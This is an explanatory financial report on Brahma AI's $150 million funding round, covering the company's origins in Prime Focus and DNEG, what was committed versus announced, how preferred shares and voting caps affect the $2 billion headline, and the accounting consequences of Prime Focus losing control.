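# Brahma AI's $150 million funding round at a $2 billion valuation

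## What Brahma AI is and how a funding round works

Brahma AI sells artificial intelligence software that large organisations use to manage, translate and generate video and audio. On 23 September 2026, Brahma AI (2026) announced that it had issued new shares to raise $150 million, including $100 million from the Indian private equity firm Multiples Alternate Asset Management. Raj (2026) reported the same day, in *Prime Focus-backed Brahma AI raises $150 million at $2 billion valuation*, that the share price values the whole company at $2 billion.

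The Brahma name is about two years old, but most of the business is much older. An established film-services group assembled it largely from companies it already owned, then added one that it bought.

### The companies behind Brahma

That group is Prime Focus, whose shares trade in Mumbai. Prime Focus' *Investor Contacts* gives its date of incorporation as 24 June 1997. The company does post-production, the work done on a film after shooting. IIFL's *Prime Focus Ltd Management Discussions* lists visual effects, animation, converting flat pictures to stereo 3D, equipment rental and technology products among its businesses. Namit Malhotra founded the company and runs it.

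DNEG is the group's UK-based visual effects and animation business. Prime Focus owns its part of Brahma through DNEG, not directly. In its list of subsidiaries for 2025-26, Prime Focus (2026) reported an 88.29% holding in DNEG S.à r.l., the company above Brahma in the group's structure.

Prime Focus Technologies is the software arm. Its main product, CLEAR, is a media asset management system. Broadcasters and studios use such systems to store recordings, find them, prepare versions and send them out. According to Digital Media World, customers could buy the CLEAR AI tools as separate modules or as a package.

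Brahma bought Metaphysic, an outside developer of AI tools that create or alter faces and voices on screen. Metaphysic's chief executive, Thomas Graham, founded the company with Chris Umé and others. It had won an emerging-technology award from the Visual Effects Society shortly before the purchase.

### From June 2024 to September 2026

Brahma says it was established in June 2024. In the quarter that ended that month, Prime Focus sold its entire holding in Prime Focus Technologies to a subsidiary of one of its own subsidiaries, according to a note in its later results (Prime Focus, 2026). The CLEAR business therefore stayed within the group. The timing fits a plan to gather the group's software in one place, but it does not prove there was one.

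Brahma acquired Metaphysic in February 2025. DNEG's *Brahma Announces the Acquisition of Metaphysic* (2025) is dated 18 February, but the first accounts in Metaphysic's *Balance Sheet as at March 31, 2025* (2026) start on 15 February, so the new ownership probably took effect a few days before the announcement. Ropes & Gray's *Brahma announces acquisition of Metaphysic* (2025) reports that the parties structured the purchase as a merger and that the enlarged Brahma was valued at $1.43 billion. The law firm acted for both Brahma and the DNEG group. DNEG expected the combined company to have more than 800 engineers and "creative technologists".

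Brahma AI Holdings' *Balance Sheet as at March 31, 2025* (2026) describes a Jersey company that DNEG S.à r.l. owned outright, with Prime Focus as the ultimate parent. It was a holding company, meaning that its business was to own shares in other companies. It held Metaphysic and reported no revenue for the year. Other parts of the present group are older companies that have been renamed. Brahma AI India Technologies used to be DNEG Creative Private Limited, and Brahma AI Canada was DAX Cloud. Because the "Brahma AI" brand covers several legal entities, anyone reading a filing has to check which one a given number belongs to.

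On 12 November 2025, Brahma AI said the integration of "technology and teams" was complete and presented Prime Focus Technologies and Metaphysic as one business under the Brahma name (Brahma AI, 2025). The funding round came ten months later.

The companies have given different accounts of Brahma's origin. In February 2025 DNEG called Brahma a company "created by the DNEG Group". In November 2025 Brahma said it was formed by combining Prime Focus Technologies with Metaphysic. By September 2026 the companies' account was that Prabhu Narasimhan had founded Brahma out of a vision of combining technology from DNEG, Metaphysic and Prime Focus Technologies. Mint's *Brahma AI raises $150 million at $2 billion valuation led by Multiples* also says Narasimhan established it, in 2024, whereas Business Today's *Prime Focus AI venture Brahma AI reaches $2 billion valuation* traces it to the CLEAR AI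 system.

These versions can all be true, since one person may conceive a company that a group then builds from its own assets. But who counts as a founder matters financially. Raj reported that Prime Focus keeps about 66% of Brahma after the new investment, a pool of shares for staff and "founder equity". Prime Focus's shareholders therefore have an interest in knowing how much of Brahma went to its founders and what they gave in return.

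### What it sells

The current product names are these:

- Brahma AI Core is a system for managing, searching and localising large stores of video and other media, as Prime Focus' *Brahma AI* describes it. It carries on the work of CLEAR.
- Brahma AI Studio is a set of creative tools for generating and enhancing content and delivering it in several languages.
- Atman makes photorealistic digital humans, computer-generated likenesses of people that speak and move.
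- Vaani produces voices in other languages and matches lip movements to them.
- Neural Performance changes an actor's mouth movements on screen to fit dialogue in another language while keeping the original performance.

Brahma AI's product names overlap. When Prime Focus announced a partnership with Google Cloud, it described an Atman as a likeness whose multilingual audio comes from Vaani, inside Studio, with Core as the underlying data platform. Business Today lists the lip-sync work on the Indian epic film *Ramayana* under Vaani, but a Brahma AI release of 29 September 2026 lists it under Neural Performance. A buyer comparing price lists or usage figures would want to check what each name covers.

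In February 2025, DNEG prominently featured Ziva, its software for simulating digital characters, which had just received a technical award from the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences. Nine months later, Brahma listed its platform's components as CLEAR, CLEAR AI, Atman and Vaani, without Ziva. Ziva may still belong to Brahma, but an investor would ask for the document that transfers it or for confirmation that it stayed with DNEG.

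### Who runs it

The leadership DNEG announced in February 2025 was explicitly temporary. Narasimhan was executive chairman, meaning a chairman who also takes part in management. Malhotra, who already ran the DNEG group, stayed on as interim chief executive. Graham became president of Brahma and was to take over as chief executive once Metaphysic was integrated. Below them, Ramki Sankaranarayanan, co-founder of Prime Focus Technologies, was president of CLEAR; Paul Salvini, DNEG's technology chief, had the same role at Brahma; and Crawford Doran was vice president of Ziva.

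The handover to Graham did not happen as planned. He was to be promoted once the integration was complete, but the November 2025 release that declared it complete quoted Narasimhan as chief executive.

| | February 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prabhu Narasimhan | Executive chairman | Chief executive | Founder and chief executive |
| Namit Malhotra | Interim chief executive | No longer chief executive | Founder and chief executive of Prime Focus |
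| Thomas Graham | President, chief executive-designate | Not chief executive | Not chief executive |
| Technology chief | Paul Salvini | Not named | Jo Plaete, also co-founder |

None of these announcements explains the change. Graham may have left, or the owners may have preferred Narasimhan for the job. The Org's *Thomas Graham* still lists him as chief executive of Metaphysic, but the profile is undated, so it doesn't settle the question. This matters to investors because Atman and Vaani came from the company Graham led. If he and his senior colleagues have gone, an investor needs to know who now understands that technology, and whether the people who left are free to compete with it.

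Plaete's title also changed the account of who founded the company. He was not among the six executives DNEG named in February 2025. IBC's *Jo Plaete* introduced him as co-founder and chief technology officer for a trade-show session on 11 September 2026, so he had the title before the round was announced. The shareholder register would be the place to check how and when he and Narasimhan acquired founder status, and any shares that may go with it.

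### How a funding round works

In a funding round, a company raises money for growth by selling part of itself to investors instead of borrowing. It usually does this by creating new shares, and it receives the money from their sale. If an existing shareholder sells shares, that shareholder gets the money instead.

Kite, an invented software company, has one million shares. A parent group holds 900,000 and the founder holds 100,000. An investor agrees to buy 250,000 new shares at $10 each, which brings Kite $2.5 million.

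| Holder | Shares before | Percentage before | Shares after | Percentage after | Value at $10 a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 900,000 | 90% | 900,000 | 72% | $9.0 million |
| Founder | 100,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 8% | $1.0 million |
| Investor | 0 | 0% | 250,000 | 20% | $2.5 million |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,250,000 | 100% | $12.5 million |

The post-money valuation is the price of a new share times the number of shares after the round. For Kite, that is $10 × 1,250,000, or $12.5 million. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation of $10 million, which is what the parties agreed Kite was worth before the investment. For Brahma, raising $150 million at a post-money valuation of $2 billion implies a pre-money valuation of $1.85 billion and a sale of 7.5% of the company.

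Kite's $12.5 million valuation is five times the $2.5 million that one investor paid for a fifth of the company. A valuation of this kind is evidence of what one buyer would pay for a small part on particular terms, and weaker evidence of what anyone would pay for the whole.

The parent's fall from 90% to 72% is called dilution. It still has 900,000 shares, but the total number of shares has grown. Dilution need not make an owner poorer. At $10 a share, the parent's holding is worth $9 million both before and after the round, because Kite has gained $2.5 million in cash. Shares given to staff or founders, however, dilute the other owners while bringing in little or no cash. If Kite also set aside 125,000 shares for employees, the total would rise to 1,375,000 and the parent's stake would drop to about 65%. Counting those reserved shares at $10 each would also raise the post-money valuation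 to $13.75 million, even though Kite would have no more cash, so it is worth checking whether a quoted valuation includes them.

Investors in private companies usually ask for preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. The most valuable of these rights is often a liquidation preference, the amount the investor receives before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. Suppose Kite's investor holds preferred shares instead of ordinary ones, with a preference equal to the $2.5 million it paid. It may either take that sum or convert to ordinary shares and take 20% of the proceeds. If Kite sells for $5 million, the investor would get $1 million by converting but $2.5 million by taking the preference. The other $2.5 million would then go to the holders of the one million ordinary shares, at $2.50 each. The investor does better by converting only if Kite sells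 for more than $12.5 million.

The investor's $10 therefore bought a share plus some insurance. Multiplying that $10 by every share in the company, including ordinary shares without the insurance, overstates what the ordinary shares are worth. The size of the overstatement depends on the exact rights. Brahma's new shares are compulsorily convertible preference shares, according to the summaries of company filings in HDFC Securities' *Prime Focus Ltd* (2026). These are a type of preferred share common in India that must eventually convert into ordinary equity. Any preference would normally end on conversion, so the date and terms of conversion matter as much as the preference itself.

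An owner's economic interest, the portion of a company's value and profits it is entitled to, can differ from its voting rights, the portion of votes it can cast. Suppose Kite's owners agree, as part of the round and before any staff shares are issued, that the parent will have only one vote for every ten shares it holds. The parent then has 90,000 of the 440,000 votes, about 20%, so the other owners can outvote it on ordinary decisions even though it is still entitled to 72% of the profits. A new investor might insist on such an arrangement if it feared that the parent would run Kite for the parent's own benefit.

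Prime Focus has agreed to separate its economic interest in Brahma's holding company from its voting rights. NDTV Profit's *Prime Focus Subsidiaries Secure $100 Million Investment From Multiples PE* puts Prime Focus's economic interest after the deal at 65.67%, while its voting rights fall from 89.27% to 24.99% once the preference shares convert.

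## Establishing what was sold, to whom and for how much

A funding announcement can add together money the company has received, money investors have committed and money they have only expressed interest in investing. Investors who have committed money have promised to pay and may have signed a contract, but the payment can still depend on conditions. Those who have only expressed interest can withdraw without penalty.

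These sums can differ widely. Neysa, an Indian company that rents out computing power for AI, announced a $1.2 billion round in February 2026, about half of it debt. Seven months later it was still arranging a $200 million instalment, according to Mint's *Neysa to raise $200 mn from Blackstone, OTPP*.

### Paid, committed or interested

Multiples' $100 million is the most certain part of Brahma's round. Prime Focus told the stock exchanges that its board had approved a binding transaction, NDTV Profit reported. Multiples can't simply back out of a binding agreement, but such agreements usually set conditions the parties must meet before any money is paid.

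The status of the other $50 million is less clear. Brahma said it had raised $150 million in all, but it also told Mint that it was still finalising documents and how many shares each investor would get. It described the other investors' money as "commitments". Some of them may have signed by then and others not.

Raj reported that Prime Focus described a further $100 million as investor demand, while Brahma AI called it interest. Neither term means that investors had committed to pay. The full amount would have brought the round to $250 million, but Brahma told Mint that it might finish at about $200 million, so the company seems to have expected to take only about half of the additional money.

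| Amount | Investor | Status when announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | Multiples | Binding agreement |
| $50 million | Others, amounts not disclosed | Described as raised, with some paperwork unfinished |
| Up to $100 million more | Others, not named | Interest, of which Brahma might accept about half |

As of early December 2026, neither Brahma nor Prime Focus appears to have announced that the sale had closed or that the round had grown. As an indirect check, NDTV Profit's *Ramayana Box Office Collection Nears Rs 1,500 Crore* reports from the group's half-year accounts that Prime Focus and its subsidiaries had cash and cash equivalents of Rs 145.56 crore on 30 September, down from Rs 688.29 crore in March. A crore is ten million, so the September figure is about $15 million. Multiples' investment alone would have brought in more than six times as much.

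The money had therefore probably not arrived by the end of September. That would not be alarming, since the announcement was only a week earlier. The accounts don't prove that it hadn't arrived, though, because a company may put new money into longer bank deposits, which do not count as cash equivalents. And if Brahma had already stopped being a subsidiary, the group's figures would no longer include its cash.

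Better proof would be the Jersey company's updated shareholder register, the return an Indian company files with the registrar after issuing shares, or a bank statement. Without one of these, a buyer should treat the $100 million as contractually committed and the other $50 million as only announced.

Reports also give different rupee figures for the deal. NDTV Profit converted the $100 million to about Rs 835 crore, which implies 83.5 rupees to the dollar. VCCircle's *Multiples PE bets on Prime Focus unit Brahma AI at $2 bn valuation* (2026) gives Rs 956 crore, or 95.6 rupees to the dollar. Results from Fractal Analytics, an unrelated Indian AI firm, support the higher figure. Its revenue was Rs 956.5 crore in the quarter to September 2026, which Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics posts first $100 mn revenue quarter* (2026) describes as its first quarter above $100 million.

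NDTV Profit seems to have used an old exchange rate. Anyone who converted its Rs 835 crore back at the current rate would get $87 million and might conclude that Multiples had cut its investment. The error doesn't cast much doubt on the dollar amounts in the same article, which add up exactly and match VCCircle's rounded ones.

### Two companies and a share swap

Multiples is buying new preference shares in two companies:

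- Multiples Private Equity Gift Fund IV is to put $54,356,600 into Brahma AI Holdings, the Jersey company at the top of the Brahma business.
- Multiples Private Equity Fund IV is to put the rupee equivalent of $45,643,400 into Brahma AI Services India.

Multiples will later exchange its Indian shares for shares in the holding company. The exchange brings in no new money, so the $45.6 million should be counted only once.

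None of the companies has explained the split. A likely reason is that India limits how much a domestic fund may invest abroad. "Gift" in the other fund's name probably refers to GIFT City, a financial zone in Gujarat from which Indian fund managers can invest overseas more freely.

The Indian company matters because it is the former Prime Focus Technologies, the business behind CLEAR. (Brahma AI India Technologies, formerly DNEG Creative, is a different company with a similar name.) The holding company reported no turnover for the year to March 2026, so a $2 billion valuation of it makes sense only if it also owns the companies that earn the revenue.

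A transfer that would give Brahma AI Holdings full ownership of Brahma AI Services India was under way months before the round. Prime Focus (2026) described the transfer in an exchange filing, when DNEG S.à r.l. held 92.23% of the Indian company and other shareholders held 7.77%. The companies seem to have still intended this result in September. NDTV Profit's figures give Prime Focus the same 65.67% economic interest in both companies once the deal is complete, as one would expect if the holding company ends up owning all of the Indian one.

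An investor should still ask for proof that the transfer went through, and for the ratio at which Multiples will swap its shares. VCCircle reports that Multiples will own 5% of the holding company after completion. That is the stake $100 million buys at a $2 billion valuation, so Multiples appears to be getting the same price on both halves of its investment.

Until the swap, Multiples' Indian fund has a direct claim on the Indian company. If that company failed or someone bought it before the swap, the fund could be paid before any money reached the holding company and its shareholders.

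The April filing also shows that a company can issue shares without raising new cash. The US arm of the Indian business was to issue new shares to replace an internal loan and some internal preference shares, and Prime Focus stated that this involved no fresh capital. The reported terms of the Multiples deal require cash, but a buyer would want to confirm that the unnamed investors are also paying cash, rather than converting loans or supplying services.

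### What Multiples' money is worth as evidence

Renuka Ramnath founded Multiples, a Mumbai-based firm that has invested in more than 35 companies. It started in 2009, according to Reuters' *India's Multiples Alternate closes over $640 million private-equity fund*. The main investors in the $640 million fund included Canada's public pension investor CPP Investments, the International Finance Corporation and State Bank of India. Multiples is thus investing on behalf of institutions that can demand an explanation if it overpays. A $100 million investment would be almost a sixth of that fund, though the two funds buying into Brahma may be larger or smaller.

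Multiples has also shown that other professional investors will buy its holdings. Outlook Business' *Multiples Closes $430 Million Continuation Fund* reports that Multiples raised a new fund to buy stakes in three companies from one of its older funds, whose investors could cash out or stay in. HarbourVest Partners, Hamilton Lane, LGT Capital Partners and TPG NewQuest, all specialists in private investments, led the purchase.

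None of this makes Multiples an expert in AI video. VCCircle's list of its investments includes the logistics firms Delhivery and InstantXP, the insurer ACKO, the technology services company QBurst and the wholesale marketplace Geniemode. Multiples told VCCircle that Brahma suits its plan to find more deals in North America and to do more in AI and enterprise software. An investor keen to enter a field may pay more than one already established there. Even so, Multiples appears to have had no earlier stake in the group, which makes its $100 million the best evidence for the price.

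### Who is behind the other $50 million

VCCircle reported that Prime Focus did not name the remaining investors. Brahma told Mint only that they were a few financial and strategic investors from Europe, West Asia and the United States. A strategic investor is usually a company that also wants to do business with the one it invests in. NDTV Profit attributed the rest of the round to "existing partners and co-investors".

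Malhotra gives a stronger hint in Brahma's own press release, where he says that he, United Al Saqer Group and Thor Björgólfsson are backing the company. But an investor can back a company by keeping shares it already owns, and Malhotra doesn't say how much, if anything, any of the three was putting into this round.

All three seem to have earlier ties to the group:

- Malhotra runs Prime Focus, Brahma's largest owner.
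- United Al Saqer, based in Abu Dhabi, joined DNEG in investing $25 million in Brahma at the time of the Metaphysic purchase, according to VCCircle.
- Björgólfsson is an Icelandic investor whose firm is called Novator. sstracker-ai's *Prime Focus Limited* (2025), a page from a website that tracks Indian exchange filings, lists Novator Capital Limited as receiving 14.3 million Prime Focus shares at Rs 120 each. It also lists 11.7 million for Narasimhan, Brahma's chief executive.

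The tracker's entry and the link between Novator Capital and Björgólfsson both need to be checked against the filing. If both are right, Björgólfsson had a reason to welcome a high price for Brahma, since it would support the value of his Prime Focus shares. Those shares traded at about Rs 276 in November 2026, more than twice what Novator Capital paid.

An existing owner's investment is weaker evidence about the price than a new investor's, because a new investor who overpays only loses money, while an existing owner also sees its old shares rise in value on paper. Suppose Brahma was really worth $1.54 billion before the round, and the round priced it at $1.85 billion, 20% more. A backer who already owned 10% and put in another $10 million would overpay by roughly $1.7 million, but its old shares would rise on paper from $154 million to $185 million. The backer couldn't spend that gain,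 but it could report it to its own investors, borrow against it, or hope that the next buyer uses the price as a guide.

Existing backers know more about the business than outsiders, so it would be a bad sign if they all refused to take part. Their money is some evidence that they don't expect Brahma to fail soon. But if the whole $50 million came from them, the $2 billion valuation would depend on one outside firm's decision to buy 5% of the company.

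### What the money is for

Brahma plans to spend more on research and development, hire salespeople and expand in the United States, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. NDTV Profit reports that it also plans to spend on computing infrastructure. Narasimhan told Raj that interactive digital humans were close to launch and that Brahma was making its system "model agnostic", or able to run on AI models from different suppliers.

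The companies have not said how much will go to each purpose. Nearly half of Multiples' money is due to go to the Indian company, although the most specific expansion plan is for the US. That may be sensible if Brahma's engineers are mostly in India, but a budget for each company would let readers check.

The cash from the new shares goes to Brahma, so the deal could reduce the parent's debt, as NDTV Profit suggests, only if Brahma's own debts leave the group's accounts or Brahma passes money to its parent. Multiples would want a contract that restricts such payments, including purchases from DNEG at generous prices, since DNEG is both an owner and a business partner.

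### How the percentages change if the round grows

New investors get 7.5% of Brahma if the round stays at $150 million. If Brahma accepts more money at the same share price, the pre-money valuation stays at $1.85 billion and the post-money valuation rises by the extra amount.

| Total raised | Post-money valuation | Multiples' share | All new investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | $1.95 billion | 5.1% | 5.1% |
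| $150 million | $2.00 billion | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| $200 million | $2.05 billion | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| $250 million | $2.10 billion | 4.8% | 11.9% |

A later headline of $2.1 billion would thus mean that Brahma had more cash, not that its business had become more valuable. The top row shows the opposite case, in which only Multiples pays. The valuation would then fall slightly, because the $2 billion figure already includes the $50 million from the other investors.

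Brahma could also raise $250 million and keep the post-money valuation at $2 billion. The pre-money valuation would then be $1.75 billion, about 5% lower than in a $150 million round, and existing shareholders would be selling part of the company at a lower price. An announcement that the round has grown should therefore include a share price or a pre-money valuation as well as the new total.

### How preferred shares can inflate the headline

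All these figures apply the price of Multiples' preferred shares to Brahma's older shares, most of which are probably ordinary. As in the Kite example, this overstates what the ordinary shares are worth, and by how much depends on the preferred shares' terms.

The companies do not appear to have published the size of any liquidation preference, who would be paid first, or when the shares convert. The following figures assume a one-times preference (equal to the sum invested), like that of Kite's investor. They also assume that investors have put in the full $150 million on these terms, nobody has converted yet, and all older shares are ordinary.

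| Brahma sells for | Multiples receives | A 5% holder of ordinary shares receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | $100 million | $19 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $46 million |
| $2 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $3 billion | $150 million | $150 million |

If every share were ordinary, Multiples' 5% of a $500 million sale would bring it $25 million. The preference raises that to $100 million at other owners' expense, so an ordinary 5% holding would bring only $19 million in the same sale. The preference makes no difference if the company sells for more than $2 billion.

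So an investor can agree to a $2 billion valuation without believing that the company is worth $2 billion. Suppose Brahma will soon be sold, and is equally likely to fetch $2 billion or $500 million. Multiples would get $100 million either way, so $100 million is a fair price for its shares. But the average sale price is $1.25 billion, so the $2 billion valuation would overstate the company's value by 60%.

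Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They studied 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used legal filings to identify the rights attached to each class of shares. They then modeled what each class would receive across a range of possible outcomes and calculated what each company had to be worth for its latest investors to have paid a fair price.

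The reported valuations were on average 48% above the model's values, and 14 companies' valuations were overstated by more than 100%. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56% on average. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. Much of the gap came from rights stronger than a one-times preference, such as a guaranteed return if the company listed on a stock exchange or a right to be paid before all other investors.

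Applying the 48% average to Brahma would reduce its $2 billion valuation to about $1.35 billion, but that would be a guess. The study covered American companies, many of which had sold several classes of preferred shares over the years, and Brahma's investors may have weaker rights. Their preference is worth little if their shares convert within months and before any sale, but it may be worth a lot if Multiples can wait years to convert.

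Terms other than preferences can also support a higher headline valuation. CtrlS, an Indian data centre company, raised money in June 2026 at a valuation of $4.8 billion, but it must meet a series of targets or risk giving CPP Investments a larger stake, according to Mint. It is not public whether Multiples has a similar right. If missed targets raised its stake from 5% to 6%, its $100 million investment would imply a valuation of about $1.67 billion.

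## Working out who owns and who controls the company

After the deal, Prime Focus will own most of Brahma but will no longer control it. It will hold a 65.67% economic interest, but its share of the votes will fall from 89.27% to 24.99%. NDTV Profit reports that Brahma will therefore change from a subsidiary of Prime Focus to an associate. A company includes all of a subsidiary's revenue, assets and debts in its group accounts, but it reports an associate, which it influences without controlling, as a single investment.

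Selling 7.5% of a company does not normally reduce its owner's share of the votes by 64 percentage points. Some other term of the deal must explain the drop. The companies do not appear to have published that term, but their filings contain enough figures to narrow down the possibilities.

### The chain of companies

A2R Holdings is the largest shareholder of Prime Focus, with 52.87% in mid-September 2025, according to FilingReader's *A2R holdings increases stake in Prime Focus limited to 52.87%* (2025). The stake rose to about 53% if sstracker-ai's figures for a share issue later that month are right. Prime Focus (2026) lists A2R, Namit Malhotra and Naresh Malhotra as its promoters, the Indian term for the people and companies that control a listed company.

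Prime Focus' *Business Responsibility and Sustainability Report* (2026) gives the holdings below that for the year to March 2026:

- Prime Focus owned 88.29% of DNEG S.à r.l. in Luxembourg.
- DNEG S.à r.l. owned 90.20% of Brahma AI Holdings in Jersey.
- Brahma AI Holdings owned all of Metaphysic and several other Brahma companies.
- DNEG S.à r.l. also owned 92.23% of Brahma AI Services India, the CLEAR business, which was not yet part of the Jersey company.

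Outsiders own shares at two of these levels. FilingReader's *Prime Focus board approves DNEG shareholder exit option* (2025) reports that Indivisual Investment has a minority stake in DNEG, which it may swap for Prime Focus shares from January 2029. VCCircle names United Al Saqer and Metaphysic's former investors, including Liberty Global, S32, TO Ventures and 8VC, as shareholders at the Jersey level. They became Brahma shareholders through the February 2025 deal, but Brahma AI Holdings' accounts for March 2025 still described it as wholly owned by DNEG. Perhaps the investors received their shares after that date.

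DNEG agreed on 1 April to a price of $90.09 million for the planned sale of the Indian company to the Jersey one, according to Prime Focus' *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2026). That equals 60% of the $150 million round. If Brahma pays in cash, most of that payment would go to DNEG, its own parent. If it pays in shares, DNEG's stake rises. An investor who thinks the round will fund research and salespeople should ask whether the payment is in cash or shares, and whether Brahma has already made it.

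Some of the old business is going to DNEG instead. Under the same restructuring, the Indian company was to sell its US arm to DNEG for around $21 million. The US arm had revenue of Rs 90.49 crore in 2024-25, compared with Rs 380.23 crore for the Indian company and its subsidiaries. Prime Focus (2026) separately disclosed that, two days earlier, the Indian company had agreed to another sale, to DNEG's Indian subsidiary for Rs 26.5 crore. Brahma is therefore smaller in some respects than the old Prime Focus Technologies, and revenue figures from before April 2026 may include customers who now deal with DNEG.

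NDTV Profit reports that Prime Focus will hold its interest through "DNEG Holdings Ltd", but no company of that name is in the March 2026 list. It may be a new company or another name for an existing one. If it is new and has outside shareholders, Prime Focus's share of Brahma is smaller than the list implies.

### How much went to staff and founders

If DNEG held 89.27% and Brahma then sold 7.5% of itself to new investors, DNEG's stake would fall to about 82.6% (89.27% × 0.925). The reported figure is 16.9 percentage points lower, at 65.67%, a difference worth about $338 million at the $2 billion valuation. The staff share pool and founder equity that Raj mentioned most likely explain the gap.

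The estimate assumes that DNEG's votes matched its economic interest before the deal, that DNEG bought no new shares, and that 89.27% and 65.67% both refer to DNEG's holding. The last assumption is the least certain. Prime Focus owns only 88.29% of DNEG, so its share of Brahma is smaller than DNEG's.

The 90.20% shown for Brahma AI Holdings in the March 2026 list is almost certainly DNEG's stake, although the column heading refers to shares held by the listed company, Prime Focus. The list also shows 100% for many companies that belong to DNEG, which can't be Prime Focus's own share, and 92.23% for the Indian company, the same figure the April filing gives for DNEG's holding. The 89.27% in September looks like the same stake in Brahma AI Holdings after a small issue of shares to others.

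The 65.67% could be either DNEG's stake or Prime Focus's share of it, with quite different results:

| | If 65.67% is DNEG's stake | If 65.67% is Prime Focus's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNEG's stake before the deal | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| After selling 7.5% to new investors | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| DNEG's stake after everything | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Further shares going to others | 16.9 points | 8.2 points |
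| Their value at $2 billion | $338 million | $164 million |
| Prime Focus's own share of Brahma | 58.0% | 65.7% |

VCCircle reports that Prime Focus and its other group companies will own 65.67% in total, which fits better with the figure being DNEG's stake. If so, Prime Focus's shareholders have a claim on about 58% of Brahma, and the widely reported 66% overstates their share by roughly $154 million. The phrase "economic interest" could support the other reading, so the company would need to confirm which is correct.

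The assumption that DNEG bought no new shares may also be wrong, because Brahma may have paid for the Indian company in shares. If it did, DNEG's stake would have been higher before other share issues diluted it, and others must have received even more shares to bring it down to 65.67%.

Taking 65.67% as DNEG's stake, and assuming the full $150 million comes in from outside the group, Brahma's ownership would look roughly like this:

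| Owner | Economic interest |
| --- | --- |
| DNEG | 65.7% |
| Staff pool, founders and possibly others | 16.9% |
| Earlier minority shareholders | 9.9% |
| Multiples | 5.0% |
| Other investors in the round | 2.5% |

The companies have not divided the 16.9% between staff and founders. A staff pool of around 10% would be ordinary for a technology company, and many investors insist on one because it lets the company hire without going back to its shareholders. That would leave about 7%, worth some $138 million, for Narasimhan, Plaete and any other founders. They may have paid for their shares, or may have to stay for several years to keep them. But founders normally get their stakes by starting a company when it is worth almost nothing, and Brahma was assembled from businesses that Prime Focus's shareholders already owned or paid for.

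### Who holds the other votes

After conversion, shareholders other than Prime Focus will own 34.3% of Brahma and cast 75.01% of the votes. On average, each of their shares will carry about 5.7 times as many votes as one of DNEG's. If the staff shares carry no votes, the ratio will be higher for some of these shareholders.

Converting Multiples' preference shares in the ordinary way could not do this. Brahma could have created a class of low-vote shares for DNEG or a class of high-vote shares for the founders. Its articles of association (the company's internal rules) could also cap DNEG's votes however many shares it holds. The 24.99% figure suggests a cap, because share counts would land just below a quarter only by coincidence. Many rules on tax, ownership disclosure and takeovers apply from 25%, but the companies haven't said which, if any, they had in mind.

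The difference would appear in the articles of association, which Jersey companies file with a public registry. A private shareholders' agreement may add further rights, such as a veto over a sale or the right to appoint directors, but a buyer can see that agreement only if the parties share it. Prime Focus (2026) reported no shares with differential voting rights at the listed parent, so the split does not come from there.

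If the other owners' votes are proportional to their shares, the founders and staff pool would together have about 37% of the votes, more than Prime Focus, and Multiples would have about 11%. The founders could then be the most powerful group in the company, provided they control the staff pool's votes. It's equally possible that the agreement gives Multiples extra votes or divides the votes so that no one has control.

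Who controls the votes matters to the price because it affects who can sell the company. With 24.99% of the votes, Prime Focus could not force a sale or a stock market listing, and it probably could not block one either. Jersey law normally requires two-thirds of the votes for major changes, so a shareholder needs more than a third to block them.

### The accounting test for control

Indian companies decide whether to consolidate another company under an accounting standard called Ind AS 110. The parent must have all of the following:

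- Power over the decisions that most affect the company's results, such as its budget and who runs it.
- Exposure to those results, for example through profits or a change in the value of its shares.
- The ability to use that power to change what it receives.

Prime Focus will keep its exposure, since it will still bear most of Brahma's gains and losses. But with 24.99% of the votes, it would ordinarily lack power over Brahma. Under Ind AS 28, a holding of 20% or more of the votes is presumed to give significant influence, so Brahma would be an associate.

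The percentages alone don't determine control, because Ind AS 110 also requires considering whether other shareholders act on the parent's behalf. Its examples of those who might do so include related parties (people or companies tied to the parent by ownership or control) and anyone who received their shares as a contribution from the parent. If Malhotra held a large block of Brahma votes personally, or if the founders received their shares from DNEG and had agreed to vote with it, Prime Focus might still have control for accounting purposes. Its auditors will need to know who holds the 75%, even if that information isn't public.

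Prime Focus's share of the votes falls only on conversion, so it would ordinarily keep control until then. But the standard also counts rights that investors can already exercise. If Multiples can convert at any time, Prime Focus might have to stop consolidating Brahma before any conversion.

### What leaves the accounts, and the gain that may appear

Once Prime Focus no longer controls Brahma, it removes Brahma's revenue, costs, cash and debts from its group accounts. It also removes the goodwill, which is the amount the group paid for businesses such as Metaphysic above the value of their identifiable assets. In their place, it reports the value of its remaining stake on a single line, adding its share of Brahma's profit or subtracting its share of the loss each year. That share depends on economic interest, so Prime Focus would still report around two-thirds of any Brahma losses despite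 having a quarter of the votes.

Group accounts leave out sales between subsidiaries. When Brahma becomes an associate, DNEG's sales to it will count as outside revenue, so the group's reported revenue could rise without any new customer.

The switch can produce a large profit on paper. Under Ind AS 110, the parent removes the former subsidiary from its accounts at book value, which is the recorded value of its assets less its debts. The parent then records the stake it has kept at fair value, roughly what the stake would sell for. The difference goes into profit.

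In the earlier Kite example, the parent's stake fell from 90% to 72% when an investor bought new shares at $10 each. Suppose Kite's book value before the investment was $1 million, of which $100,000 belonged to the founder, and the parent lost control when the investor paid.

| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Fair value of the parent's 900,000 shares at $10 | $9.0 million |
| Plus the founder's share of the old book value | $0.1 million |
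| Less Kite's old book value | $1.0 million |
| Gain reported by the parent | $8.1 million |

The parent received no cash, but it reports a gain of $8.1 million because the carrying value of its stake rose from $900,000 to $9 million. If its shares were worth only $6 each, because they lack the investor's preference and most of the votes, the gain would be $4.5 million. If the stake were worth only $700,000, the parent would report a loss of $200,000. If Kite then lost $1 million in its first year as an associate, the parent would record $720,000 of that loss.

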